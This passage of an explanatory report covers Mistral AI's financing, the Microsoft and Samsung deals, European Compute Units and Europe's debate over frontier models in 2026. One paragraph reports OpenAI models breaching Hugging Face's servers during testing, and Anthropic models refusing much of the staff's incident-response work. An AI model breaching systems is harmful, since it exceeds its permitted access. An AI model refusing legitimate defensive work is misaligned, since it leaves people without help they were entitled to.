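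Cost, as well as fear of the US government, gave companies a reason to use several models. Companies usually pay for AI by the token, a small piece of text, and their bills are rising because automated agents use so many. Orange said Uber had spent its entire 2026 token budget in four months. Renault said the rising cost was forcing it to adapt. A company can save money by sending simple tasks to a cheap model and reserving the best one for hard problems. All four companies had started mixing models before the June order, so their choice of suppliers is weak evidence of the order's effect. Marchandon reports more cautiously that the restrictions were pushing large companies to spread their risk faster.

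### Where a model runs and who controls it

A data centre in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running. The shutdown covered Anthropic's own service and the copies of the model that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered, so a customer using Fable 5 through an Amazon data centre in Germany would also have lost it. The French Council likewise writes that hosting on French soil would not remove the risk of a "kill switch" on American services, though it might give France some leverage in negotiations.

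A European owner for the data centre would not have solved the problem either. If Anthropic had licensed Fable 5 to a French cloud company and put the weights on the company's machines, the order would still have bound Anthropic and forced it to withdraw the licence. The French company might have been able to keep the model running, but doing so would have broken its contract and perhaps US export law, and put its supply of Nvidia chips at risk.

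The table compares several ways in which a European company might use a model.

| Model and where it runs | After the June order | What a wider US order could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic or an American cloud | Stopped | Keep it off for longer |
| Opus 4.8, from Anthropic | Kept working | Stop it |
| Open weights on an American cloud | Kept working | Stop the cloud service; the customer could move the model |
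| Mistral's service on Mistral's own machines | Kept working | Block new chips |
| Downloaded open weights on the company's own machines | Kept working | Block new chips |

Downloaded weights suit Orange, which wants AI that "will never be switched off on a whim". The company says it can run any open model on its own infrastructure, including Chinese ones, and compares this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison is fair with regard to supply, and a model on Orange's own machines need not send data to China. But a model, unlike a painting, may contain biases or security problems that its user will not notice.

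Customers of Mistral's online service still depend on Mistral, which is subject mainly to French and EU law. This should reassure a German manufacturer more than a bank in London or Singapore, because EU countries have their own export controls.

Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left in open source. He overstated the second point, since Siemens uses Nvidia's Nemotron and Mistral still publishes weights. OVHcloud also competes with Mistral in renting out computing power. But in October Mistral's newest model still trailed the best American systems, so the June order is not evidence that Mistral could have replaced Fable 5. The easiest substitutes were American models that the order did not cover, such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

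### What Mistral gained

The order brought Mistral a lot of attention. Its chief executive had a seat at the Evian lunch, and people discussing European AI sovereignty named Mistral more often than any other company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*. Critics elsewhere in the EU thought a single French champion was a weak basis for a European industry.

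Mistral also had competition for customers worried about the United States. The Canadian company Cohere had bought the German AI company Aleph Alpha earlier in the year. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, went to Evian to find partners across the G7 and promised them ownership of their models and data. A German ministry worried about US orders might consider a Canadian supplier with a German subsidiary about as safe as a French one.

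It is hard to tell how many customers Mistral gained because of the order. It had more large customers in September than in February, but Airbus and BMW had announced their agreements before the order. The order is more likely to have influenced Amadeus, a travel technology company that backed Mistral's plan for new data centres in August and gave continuity of service as one of its reasons. The June shutdown would have made that concern more pressing.

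Mistral could have taken on only a small share of Anthropic's users anyway. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Mistral's largest site, Bruyères-le-Châtel, could support about 44,000 permanent AI assistants. If an ordinary user needs a hundredth as much computing as a permanent assistant, the site could serve 4.4 million people, or about 2 per cent of 200 million, the low end of Anthropic's figure. Its capacity in June may have been lower, because some of its chips may not have been running yet.

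## July to September 2026: Microsoft, advance buyers and Samsung fund the expansion

Mistral needed more data centres to serve many more people, but it did not have the €5 billion or more that its 2027 target still required. Between July and September 2026 it raised money from Microsoft, from a group of European organisations that agreed to buy computing in advance, and from new shareholders led by Samsung. All of them wanted something in return, and Mistral could lose its independence through the contracts it signed as well as the shares it sold.

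### What Microsoft agreed to buy

On 21 July Microsoft committed billions of dollars to use part of Mistral's GPU capacity in Europe. In their joint announcement, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said Microsoft would use the chips to develop AI and run its own cloud services. They did not disclose the deal's exact value or the amount of computing power, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*, and Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics.

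The announcement describes Microsoft as a customer paying for a service, though several headlines said it was "funding" Mistral's expansion. Dastin reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the deal gave the company no new stake in Mistral. Microsoft already owns some Mistral shares from a $16 million investment under their 2024 partnership. Because it bought no more, competition authorities have less reason to examine the relationship again.

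Microsoft buys computing capacity this way from several companies. An earlier deal with the cloud company Nebius was worth up to $19.4 billion and covered more than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to RTTNews' *Microsoft Strikes $19.4 Bln Deal With Nebius To Boost AI Capacity*. That is at most $194,000 per chip. At that price, $2 billion, about the minimum for a "multibillion" deal, would pay for roughly 10,000 chips.

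The deal matters much more to Mistral than to Microsoft. If Microsoft paid $2 billion over five years, Mistral would receive $400 million a year, about as much as its annualised revenue in February. Microsoft had already committed $33 billion to Nebius and similar companies, so it could replace Mistral fairly easily. Mistral would struggle to find another customer that large, which gives Microsoft some influence over it even without more shares.

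But Mistral owns and runs the machines. If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop dealing with Mistral, Mistral would lose income, but its other customers could keep using its data centres. This is much safer for Mistral than running its own service on Google's cloud. It could still get into trouble later if it had borrowed to buy chips for Microsoft and could not find anyone else to use them.

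### Whether the deal covers Borlänge

Reporters have confirmed only France as a location for the data centres. The joint announcement mentions only "Europe". Dastin wrote that customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud would be able to develop software using Mistral's data centres in France, and SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft to build out Azure infrastructure* (2026) also places them there. The directory Baxtel is the only source that adds Sweden.

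The choice of chips does point towards Borlänge. Microsoft and Mistral said the new capacity would use thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs. Mistral had promised in February to fill Borlänge with Vera Rubins, whereas its main French site, Bruyères-le-Châtel, uses older chips. Microsoft might also use Swedish capacity for its own AI development while its Azure customers used the French data centres. However, Mistral could put Vera Rubins in a new French site, so Microsoft's presence at Borlänge is possible but unconfirmed.

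Borlänge may have room for only about 7,200 GPUs, so a contract for 10,000 would more than fill it. Vera Rubin chips will probably cost more than GB300s, but even 5,000 of them would take up most of the building. Mensch's forecast of €2 billion in revenue from Borlänge would then look fairly safe, but Mistral's European customers would have to find much of their capacity elsewhere.

### The companies' answer on sovereignty

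In February Mensch argued that countries gain little from building data centres only for US hyperscalers, but five months later he agreed to supply Microsoft. The two positions are only just compatible. In the arrangement he criticised, an American company owns the chips and keeps most of the revenue, while the host country supplies land and electricity. Mistral owns the chips it will run for Microsoft, keeps any profit they make, and has committed only part of its capacity.

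Mistral had also planned to serve American companies from the start. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* presented the company's computing service as an alternative to US and Chinese clouds, but offered it to American and Chinese companies too, if they wanted to serve European customers from within the region.

Smith answered that the partnership would "combine American and European technology" and provide "continuous and assured access". He also argued that Europeans could rely on Mistral's models without using OpenAI's or Anthropic's, according to 李's *微软再度加码欧洲AI布局，与Mistral签署"数十亿美元"数据中心合作协议*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Mensch told Reuters that he and Microsoft were "working together on closing the gap on the infrastructure side in Europe".

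Mensch's answer is reasonable, since more European data centres will be built if Microsoft helps pay for them. But Smith promised more than he can guarantee. A month earlier, a US order had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 off Microsoft's cloud. A similar order to Microsoft could cut off a French bank that reached Mistral's machines through Azure. US warrants would also cover any of the bank's data that Microsoft controlled.

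Dastin described the deal as giving regulated industries an alternative to infrastructure under US control. The data centres are outside US control, but a customer who buys access to them from Microsoft is still dealing with an American company. A bank that wanted to avoid this would have to sign with Mistral directly.

The two companies will encourage customers to buy through Microsoft instead. They plan to sell together, pay for trial projects and hand out Azure credits, which customers can spend only on Microsoft's cloud. Mistral Medium 3.5 is now available in Foundry, where developers build AI applications, and in Copilot Studio, where companies make their own assistants. Foundry also offers OCR 4, which reads documents. Smith told the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft earns money from the cloud service and Mistral from use of its models. Mistral can reach far more customers this way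 than through its own sales staff, but many of them will become more dependent on Azure.

Mensch had told a conference in May that an AI provider needs "to own the full stack", according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering*. When Mistral sells through Foundry, Microsoft owns the layer the customer deals with.

### Running Mistral's models without a connection to Microsoft

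The deal also lets customers keep much more control by running Mistral's open models on Azure Local, Microsoft software that runs on servers in a customer's own building. They can run the models with a connection to Microsoft's cloud or fully disconnected from the outside world.

A hospital that wants to summarise patient records could install servers, copy the software and the model's weights onto them, and cut the outside connection. Doctors would then send requests over the hospital's internal network, and Microsoft could not read the records or turn the model off.

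The hospital would still need Microsoft for updates. If a US order stopped those updates, the hospital could run Mistral's weights with other software, which it could also have done from the start without paying Microsoft. Azure Local mainly saves work for an organisation whose staff already know Microsoft's tools.

### How a European Compute Unit works

On 11 August Mistral introduced the European Compute Unit (ECU), a way for European organisations to pay for data centres before they exist. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, describes it as a forward sale, in which the buyer commits now to something the seller will deliver later. It works roughly as follows:

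1. A company commits to spend money on Mistral's computing for around five years, with no right to leave early.
2. Mistral adds this commitment to those of other buyers and uses the total to persuade lenders and investors to finance new capacity.
3. Mistral leases sites, buys chips and installs them.
4. Once the capacity opens, the company uses its units for any product on Mistral Compute. It could rent GPUs to train its own model one year, for example, and run a finished model the next.

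The buyer takes the risk that Mistral delivers late or never delivers. Mistral announced no price, number of units or compensation for delays. The headline on Stanciuc's article overstates the sale. One gigawatt is the most that Mistral hopes to build by 2030, and the first buyers may have committed to only a small part of it.

In return, buyers get a place in the queue for computing capacity, which Mistral's managers expect to remain scarce. Mistral also wrote that buyers' combined demand would help determine what it builds, where, and for whom, though Mistral keeps control of the machines. ECU buyers commit to Mistral's computers but can run other companies' open models on them.

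ECUs fit Mistral's February promise better than the Microsoft deal does, because European customers buy them directly from a European operator. But the two may compete for capacity, which Mistral now has to divide between Microsoft, the ECU buyers, its other customers and its own research. By May it had announced only 77 MW. If Nvidia delivered fewer chips than expected, Mistral would have to choose which of these uses to delay.

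### What a buyer gains or loses when prices change

Suppose a manufacturer commits €10 million a year for five years and receives 2.5 million GPU-hours a year at €4 each, enough to run about 285 GPUs around the clock. The table compares its €50 million bill with what the same hours would have cost on the open market.

| Market price after the first year | Cost of the same hours on the market | Result for the buyer |
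|---|---|---|
| Falls 20 per cent a year | €33.6 million | Loses €16.4 million |
| Stays at €4 | €50 million | Breaks even |
| Rises 10 per cent a year | €61.1 million | Gains €11.1 million |

Prices for a given chip tend to fall as newer chips do more work for the same money, which is a good reason not to sign a five-year contract. But chips were scarce in 2026, and a company that waited might have had to pay more or go without.

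The loss also depends on how Mistral prices the units. If each unit buys a fixed number of hours, the manufacturer bears the whole fall in prices. If each unit is worth a fixed amount in euros, spent at Mistral's prices at the time of use, €10 million would buy more hours each year as prices fell. This requires Mistral to lower its prices along with everyone else, which a customer with no right to leave cannot easily force it to do.

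A one-year delay could also be expensive, because the manufacturer would have to rent 2.5 million hours elsewhere. That would cost €10 million if the market price was still €4 an hour. The manufacturer would then pay for that year's computing twice, unless the contract waived payment for the missing year or extended the term.

### The first five buyers

The first five buyers are ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM, according to Stanciuc. All are large and well known, but most have reasons to support Mistral besides needing its computers.

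ASML owned about 11 per cent of Mistral in August, so buying computing from Mistral could also raise the value of its own stake. Suppose ASML ordered €50 million of capacity and the news raised Mistral's value by 1 per cent, or €117 million. ASML's stake would gain about €13 million, about a quarter of the order, while a customer without shares would gain nothing from the rise. CMA CGM also owns shares in Mistral, although it has a large AI project of its own that needs computing.

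As a French state institution, Caisse des Dépôts may well have signed even if a cheaper supplier was available. Its order is good evidence that the French state wants Mistral to succeed, but a poor guide to what private companies would buy.

The other two of the five buyers, Amadeus and Capgemini, are not known shareholders. Capgemini is an IT services company, so it may be buying capacity for its clients rather than for itself. It also co-owns Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in France, so it is not relying on Mistral alone. Amadeus, a travel technology company, is the best evidence of independent demand among the five. But one company does not prove that many others will follow, and Mistral would need many more buyers to fill a gigawatt.

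### Why advance orders help Mistral borrow

An order from a shareholder is weak evidence of demand, but it may still be good security for a loan, because a bank mainly cares whether the buyer will pay. ASML and a French state institution almost certainly will pay.

This matters for limited-recourse loans like the one Mistral took in March, because the project's own income has to repay them. Suppose the lenders require €1.30 of contracted income, after running costs, for every €1 of repayments. Contracts that bring in €130 million a year after those costs would then support repayments of €100 million a year. At 8 per cent interest over five years, Mistral could borrow about €400 million, or about €800 million if it doubled that income.

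The ban on early exit is essential. If buyers could leave when prices fell, they would do so just when Mistral had most trouble replacing them, and a careful bank would ignore much of the contracted income. Buyers accept the risk of falling prices so that Mistral can borrow more cheaply, and they should expect a discount in return.

Microsoft's commitment probably helps in the same way. If it brought in $400 million a year and half went on running costs, the remaining $200 million would support a loan of about $600 million on these terms. The five ECU buyers would need to place very large orders to match that, so Microsoft, an American company, may be doing more than any of them to pay for European data centres.

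### Samsung and the €3 billion round

On 8 September Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion by selling new shares, in what it called the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) puts the company's valuation at €21.3 billion including the new cash, so the new shares make up about 14 per cent of the company. Without the new cash, investors valued Mistral at €18.3 billion, 56 per cent more than at the end of the ASML round a year earlier.

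Samsung Electronics led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched and the Swedish firm EQT manages, and PSG Equity, an American firm that already owned Mistral shares. The round also brought in Luxembourg's government, the American investment firm Advent, and funds managed by BlackRock. Existing shareholders including ASML, Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Nvidia and the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz bought more shares. Microsoft did not take part, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

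Mistral plans to spend the money on chips for training, data centres and sales staff, including in India and the United States. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, stressed research. Even if Mistral spent all €3 billion on computing capacity, it would get only about 70 MW at Mensch's estimate of €43 million per megawatt, short of the 123 MW it still needed in May. It therefore needs money from customers and banks as well as shareholders. Much of the money will go to Nvidia, which invested in the round and so will get some of its investment back as sales.

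Samsung has not disclosed how much it invested. 권 (2026), in the Korean news report *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도*, says foreign media had put the amount under discussion in July at up to €1 billion. That would buy 4.7 per cent of Mistral. ASML would still own more than 9 per cent even if it had bought nothing in this round, so Samsung probably has much less influence than its place at the top of the investor list suggests.

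Samsung has commercial reasons for investing. Mensch visited its Hwaseong chip campus on 2 April, where he reportedly discussed supplies of AI memory with the head of its chip business. Samsung also plans to use Mistral's models in its chip operations to improve yields, the share of chips that work, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung invests in Europe's most prominent AI startup, Mistral, to improve chips*. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) notes that manufacturers led Mistral's last two funding rounds. Both hoped to use its models in their own work.

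Samsung makes memory, which Mensch had told French MPs was scarce, so Mistral could benefit from having the company as a shareholder. But much of the memory Mistral needs comes inside Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia chooses who supplies that memory. Samsung can help with a shortage of parts, but it doesn't give Mistral an alternative to Nvidia.

### Who controls Mistral now

Europeans supplied half of the €3 billion and hold two-thirds of Mistral's shares, according to Journal du Net, citing Mensch's interview with the radio station France Inter. They also hold three-quarters of the votes on its board. The round barely changed the balance of ownership. If half the new shares went to Europeans and nobody sold existing ones, Europeans would have owned about 69 per cent before the round.

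A three-quarters majority should let European directors decide most matters, unless other investors have negotiated vetoes. If Samsung invested €1 billion, its stake would be just under the 5 per cent threshold at which auditors would examine an owner under CADA, the EU's proposed cloud law.

According to Mensch's figures, non-European investors own about 33 per cent of Mistral, which is within the 39 per cent limit on combined foreign ownership for France's SecNumCloud certificate. But Mensch may have counted British investors as European, and the certificate's rules treat them as foreign. If British investors held more than about 6 per cent, Mistral would be over the limit.

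The French press was divided on what this meant. *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* (Boero, 2026), in Journal du Net, examined how far the "French champion" still controlled its own capital and concluded that Mistral remained a European company. The harshest verdict came from Frédéric Dulin, an executive at a French defence AI company, in Atlantico's *L'IA souveraine en location* (2026). He wrote that Mistral gets its capital from Seoul, its processors from Santa Clara (Nvidia's headquarters) and its distribution from Redmond (Microsoft's), while France provides the land, the electricity and the engineers.

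Dulin is right about the processors but only partly right about the distribution, since Mistral also sells directly. He is wrong about the capital, because Europeans put in half the money and Samsung's share was probably no more than a third. He also complains that Europe fails to use its power as the United States did when it turned subsidies to the chipmaker Intel into a 10 per cent stake. But public investors in Europe are doing something similar on a smaller scale, since the Scaleup Europe Fund, Luxembourg and Bpifrance all bought Mistral shares in this round.

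Samsung's investment does little to weaken Mistral's claim to be European, because Samsung is a minority shareholder and the US government has less power over it than over Mistral's American investors. Microsoft's contract deserves more scrutiny. Microsoft owns a very small stake in Mistral but may provide a large part of Mistral's revenue, and CADA's auditors could treat long contracts as a source of control.

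Foreign ownership could become a bigger problem if Mistral keeps raising money in the same way. At Mensch's price, a gigawatt would cost about fourteen times what Mistral raised in September. If Mistral sold another 14 per cent of the company in each new round, half of it to non-Europeans, their combined share would pass SecNumCloud's 39 per cent limit after three more rounds. Mistral could avoid this by borrowing more or finding more European investors. It could also list its shares on a stock exchange, but anyone could then buy them, and Bergqvist said in September that the company was not discussing a listing.

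## October to December 2026: must Europe build its own leading models?

On 11 August 2026, the day it introduced the ECU, Mistral AI announced that its platform would host GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral was raising money for data centres at the time and planned to run the model in them. It wrote that control over where AI runs is "only one part of AI sovereignty", and that customers also need control over the model.

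GLM-5.2 was an obvious choice because in June it had become the best open-weight model on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. According to the company's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), the model scored 51, seven points more than the next-best open-weight models, and no model of similar ability cost less per task.

Until then, the argument over European AI had mostly been about who ran the computers and who could switch them off. If a French company could offer a Chinese model from a French data centre, it was less clear why Europe needed to train leading models. By October, politicians and chief executives were arguing in public about whether it did.

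### What open weights from abroad secure

A bank that downloads GLM-5.2 can keep using and adapting it whatever happens to Z.ai or to relations between the EU and China, just as it can with Mistral's open models. If it uses the copy on Mistral's platform instead, it can move to another host later and keep the same weights.

The bank can inspect the model only up to a point. GLM-5.2 consists of 744 billion numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. The bank can test how the model behaves, but would probably miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. It also cannot check what the model learned from unless the maker publishes the training data. Mistral, too, kept the training data secret when it released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Liesenfeld (2025) criticised the company for this on the European Open Source AI Index, arguing that it made proper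 evaluation and compliance testing impossible.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, has questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models. He told Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, that someone could adjust a model to leak secrets from a company's systems. This is a real risk for an AI agent that can read files and use the internet, but a much smaller one for a model that summarises documents on a closed network. The warning was awkward for Mistral, which had announced eleven weeks earlier that it would host a Chinese open model.

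Downloading the weights gives the bank no right to the next version. Z.ai decides whether, when and under what licence to publish it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mistral-Chef* that two other Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, already come with conditions that their makers can change for later versions. Stock added that Chinese models might one day face export controls. The old version would still work, but it would soon be out of date. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 11 points more than its predecessor, which was the same size.

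### "Build or surrender"

On 15 October, Mensch argued for European models in a LinkedIn essay called "Build or surrender". He called leaving the most advanced models to the US and China "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Five days later he said on a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building them.

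His economic argument starts from the internet. Europe built applications on other people's platforms, he wrote, and its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He expects AI to be worse, because the internet at least runs on open protocols that nobody owns. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, forbid certain uses or withdraw a version, and everyone who has built on it has to accept the change.

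Mensch accepts that open models from abroad solve part of this problem, but argues that a country that doesn't help make them has no say in what comes next. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence," he wrote. He also had security in mind, since a state needs to examine and adapt the systems it relies on and be sure it will continue to have them.

Jarek Kutylowski, the chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agrees with him. Kutylowski gave the example of software companies, which now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States. A European model would keep some of it in Europe, but less than he implies, because about €33 of every €100 a customer pays Mistral goes on chips, mostly from Nvidia, according to the rough cost figures used earlier.

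### What the €260 billion shows

Mensch's figure is very close to the €264 billion in the 2025 briefing for the European Parliament, so both probably come from the same estimate. That estimate covers all foreign suppliers, so some of the money may go to non-American companies.

The total is believable, at nearly €600 a year for each person in the EU, but it is a gross figure. The University of Bonn put Europe's whole digital trade deficit at more than $350 billion over three years, or roughly €100 billion a year. That is much lower, partly because a deficit subtracts what Europe sells abroad. American companies also spend some of what they earn in Europe on European staff and data centres.

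A more serious problem is that most of the €260 billion pays for things like office software, databases and storage, not AI. A better model from Mistral would not replace these, and European companies would still have had to pay for them if the suppliers had been European. The figure is useful only as a warning that a company can charge for decades once its customers find it hard to leave.

So far, AI models seem easier to leave than cloud platforms, because retesting automated tasks is usually less work than moving years of files and rewriting software. If switching stays this easy, a model's owner can't raise prices much without losing customers. Mensch's comparison with the internet will be much more convincing if models come to hold years of a company's working history, as its cloud account does now.

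### Control over use, and a European backup

Mensch's argument about control is stronger than his argument about money. The US order in June showed that a government can take a leading model away from Europeans overnight. A month later, the software platform Hugging Face found that a model's owner can also limit how it is used without withdrawing it. OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, and Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with help from Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The Anthropic models' safeguards made them refuse much of the work, according to Nolan, so the staff switched to an open model.

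That model came from Z.ai. Its open weights solved Hugging Face's problem, and its Chinese origin did not matter. The case for European models therefore depends mainly on the chance that developers elsewhere will stop releasing good open models, or that European governments will forbid their use in sensitive work. Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese business site, points out that OpenAI also began as an open organisation and later closed its models.

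The same article compares a European model to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. Europe built Galileo even though the American GPS was free, because the US military controlled GPS and had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. On this view, Mistral only has to be good enough that Europe could refuse an unreasonable offer, even if it isn't the best. This is probably the best argument for Mistral, but a navigation satellite stays useful for many years, while a model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new models.

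Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, raised another argument, about skills, in reply to Mensch's essay. He said that leading laboratories are where young researchers learn how AI works and where many start-ups begin. Huxiu adds that papers often leave out the most valuable practical knowledge, such as how to coordinate tens of thousands of chips or rescue a training run that has crashed.

Europe would lose something if nobody there did this work. But Mistral's founders learned their skills in the Paris offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. Those offices are less secure than a European headquarters because managers in California can close them. Even so, Europeans can learn the skills without a leading European company, and they can learn most of them at a lab somewhat behind the leaders.

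### The case for applying other people's models

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, by contrast, said in her State of the Union address in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology itself, according to Huxiu.

Adoption figures support her case. Only 20 per cent of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania. A Romanian company that has never used AI will gain far more from starting with an ordinary model than from having a slightly better one.

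However, low adoption is a weak reason to stop building models, because building models and increasing adoption are mostly funded from different sources. Samsung, for example, would not have spent the money it invested in Mistral on training Romanian workers to use AI. Public money could fund either, and the Commission has not fully followed its president's advice on this. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages.

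Max Junestrand runs Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers. He thinks trying to build a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now is wishful thinking, and that the opportunity lies in applications that use models as raw material. Legora runs entirely on models it buys, and investors valued it at $8.5 billion. If models become interchangeable, he will probably be right, because most of the profit will go to whoever does something useful with them.

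When someone asked Junestrand whether getting the newest models later than American companies puts Europeans at a disadvantage, he said that of course it does. This is the weakest point in his argument, because a foreign government could keep the best models for its own companies, a risk that rice importers do not usually worry about.

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A law firm can summarise contracts with last year's model, but an electricity company may need a newer one to defend itself against attackers who have this year's. Europe can sensibly buy models for work like the law firm's and still want one it controls for work like the electricity company's. That aim is narrower than Mensch's and would earn Mistral less.

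Cornelißen thinks both sides overlook what companies can do for themselves. A business in Cologne has no more control over a model from Paris than over one from San Francisco, though the two come under different laws. It is safer if it has already chosen a replacement and written its software so that it can change models. Cornelißen also points out that both sides have a commercial interest in their arguments, since Mensch sells models and Junestrand depends on buying them.

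### How good Mistral's models are

Mistral presented Large 4, its new trillion-parameter model, on 6 October. The company promised the strongest open-weight AI outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). In *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, Saillofest (2026) wrote that the model made France third in the world but was technically less spectacular than its publicity.

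In the first independent tests, a preview version of Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, the best result for a model from outside the US and China (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and 60 per cent of its index now depends on questions or answers that the company keeps private. The Mistral Large 4 preview fell from 38 points to 25, level with Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Twelve open models lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Developers can train a model on public test questions, even by accident, and keeping the questions private prevents this. That may explain part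 of the fall, but the new index also includes different tasks, and the open models did especially badly on those in scientific research.

Mistral published the finished model's weights on 29 October. The table shows the model's score on 2 November, recorded by Raschka (2026), and the scores Artificial Analysis (2026) gave other models on 27 October. All these scores are from the new index, so they can't be compared with GLM-5.2's score of 51 in June.

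| Model | Company | Weights on 2 November | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Promised | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 32 |
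| **Large 4** | **Mistral (France)** | **Open** | **26** |

Large 4 is therefore far behind the best American models and clearly behind the best Chinese ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi still led the open-weight models on another of Artificial Analysis's indexes on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The American companies also released stronger models in November.

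Mistral's own claims are more favourable. It says Large 4 narrowly beats every other open model on a separate Artificial Analysis index for coding agents. It also says three more weeks of training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, from 28 to 41 per cent, level with GLM-5.3. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67 per cent on that test. Mistral could say its model matched the best open model partly because Kimi's weights were released six days later.

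Large 4 looks weak on other coding tests. Raschka gives it 18.9 out of 100 for coding, weighted 40 per cent Terminal-Bench and 60 per cent FrontierCode, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. If Large 4 scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench, it must have scored only about 4 per cent on FrontierCode. Even if its Terminal-Bench score was 28 per cent, as in the preview, its FrontierCode score would be about 13 per cent, less than half of DeepSeek's 28. A company choosing a model for programming should test it on its own code before trusting either ranking.

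Price is another difficulty. Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the finished model uses 47 per cent fewer tokens than GLM-5.3, but that would make it cheaper only if its price per token is not much higher than GLM-5.3's.

Large 4 is still impressive given how little computing power went into it. Stock said Mistral trained it on a 10 MW cluster in France, which is about 1 per cent of the power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Mistral can reasonably argue that it would do better with more chips. But customers pay for results, and they can get better ones from Chinese models for less. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average. A European company therefore gives up fairly little by avoiding American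 models if it is happy to use Chinese ones, but considerably more if it insists on a French one.

### Ecosia leaves Mistral

Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine that promotes itself as green and European, replaced Mistral in October with a set of open models that includes the Chinese Qwen, GLM and Kimi. It gets them through Melious, a German platform. Christian Kroll, Ecosia's founder and chief executive, said the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality. Politico reported the story, and TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises it.

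Ecosia had moved from OpenAI to Mistral only in May. It explained in *Our AI just got even better* that it wanted European technology "not subject to political whims" and might one day host its AI itself. Five months later, according to 杨 (2026) in *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型*, Kroll complained of overloaded servers and said Mistral's model was a year behind its competitors. He was presumably not judging Large 4, which Mistral had presented only two days before that report.

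Kroll gave two other reasons, which are less convincing. He objected to the nuclear power in France's electricity, although nuclear power emits very little carbon. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, thought this was audacious coming from a German company, given how Germany makes its own electricity. Kroll also said Mistral was not truly sovereign because it depends on international investors. But Europeans own about two-thirds of Mistral, and the developers of Qwen, GLM and Kimi are Chinese.

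Ecosia is only one customer, and the figures come from Kroll himself, but he seems to have kept what he wanted from Mistral in May. The models run on European servers, according to Huxiu, and Ecosia can move them or host them itself, so a European host is enough for a customer like this.

Mistral sells both models and hosting, so it lost two kinds of revenue when Ecosia left. If Ecosia had switched to GLM-5.2 on Mistral's platform, Mistral would at least have kept the hosting revenue. That gives Mistral a good commercial reason to offer rivals' models.

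Hosting alone may not pay for new models. On Mensch's figures, about €50 of every €100 a customer pays covers computing costs. If Mistral had halved its price to keep Ecosia, and the work needed as many chips as before, it would have had nothing left for research. It could charge more for reliable service, and in August it began testing a "priority tier" with guaranteed service levels. But anyone with GPUs can download GLM-5.2 and compete to host it, which is likely to keep prices low. If more of Mistral's customers prefer Chinese models, it will be harder for Mistral to pay for the European ones that Mensch says Europe needs.

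### Six times the computing in a year

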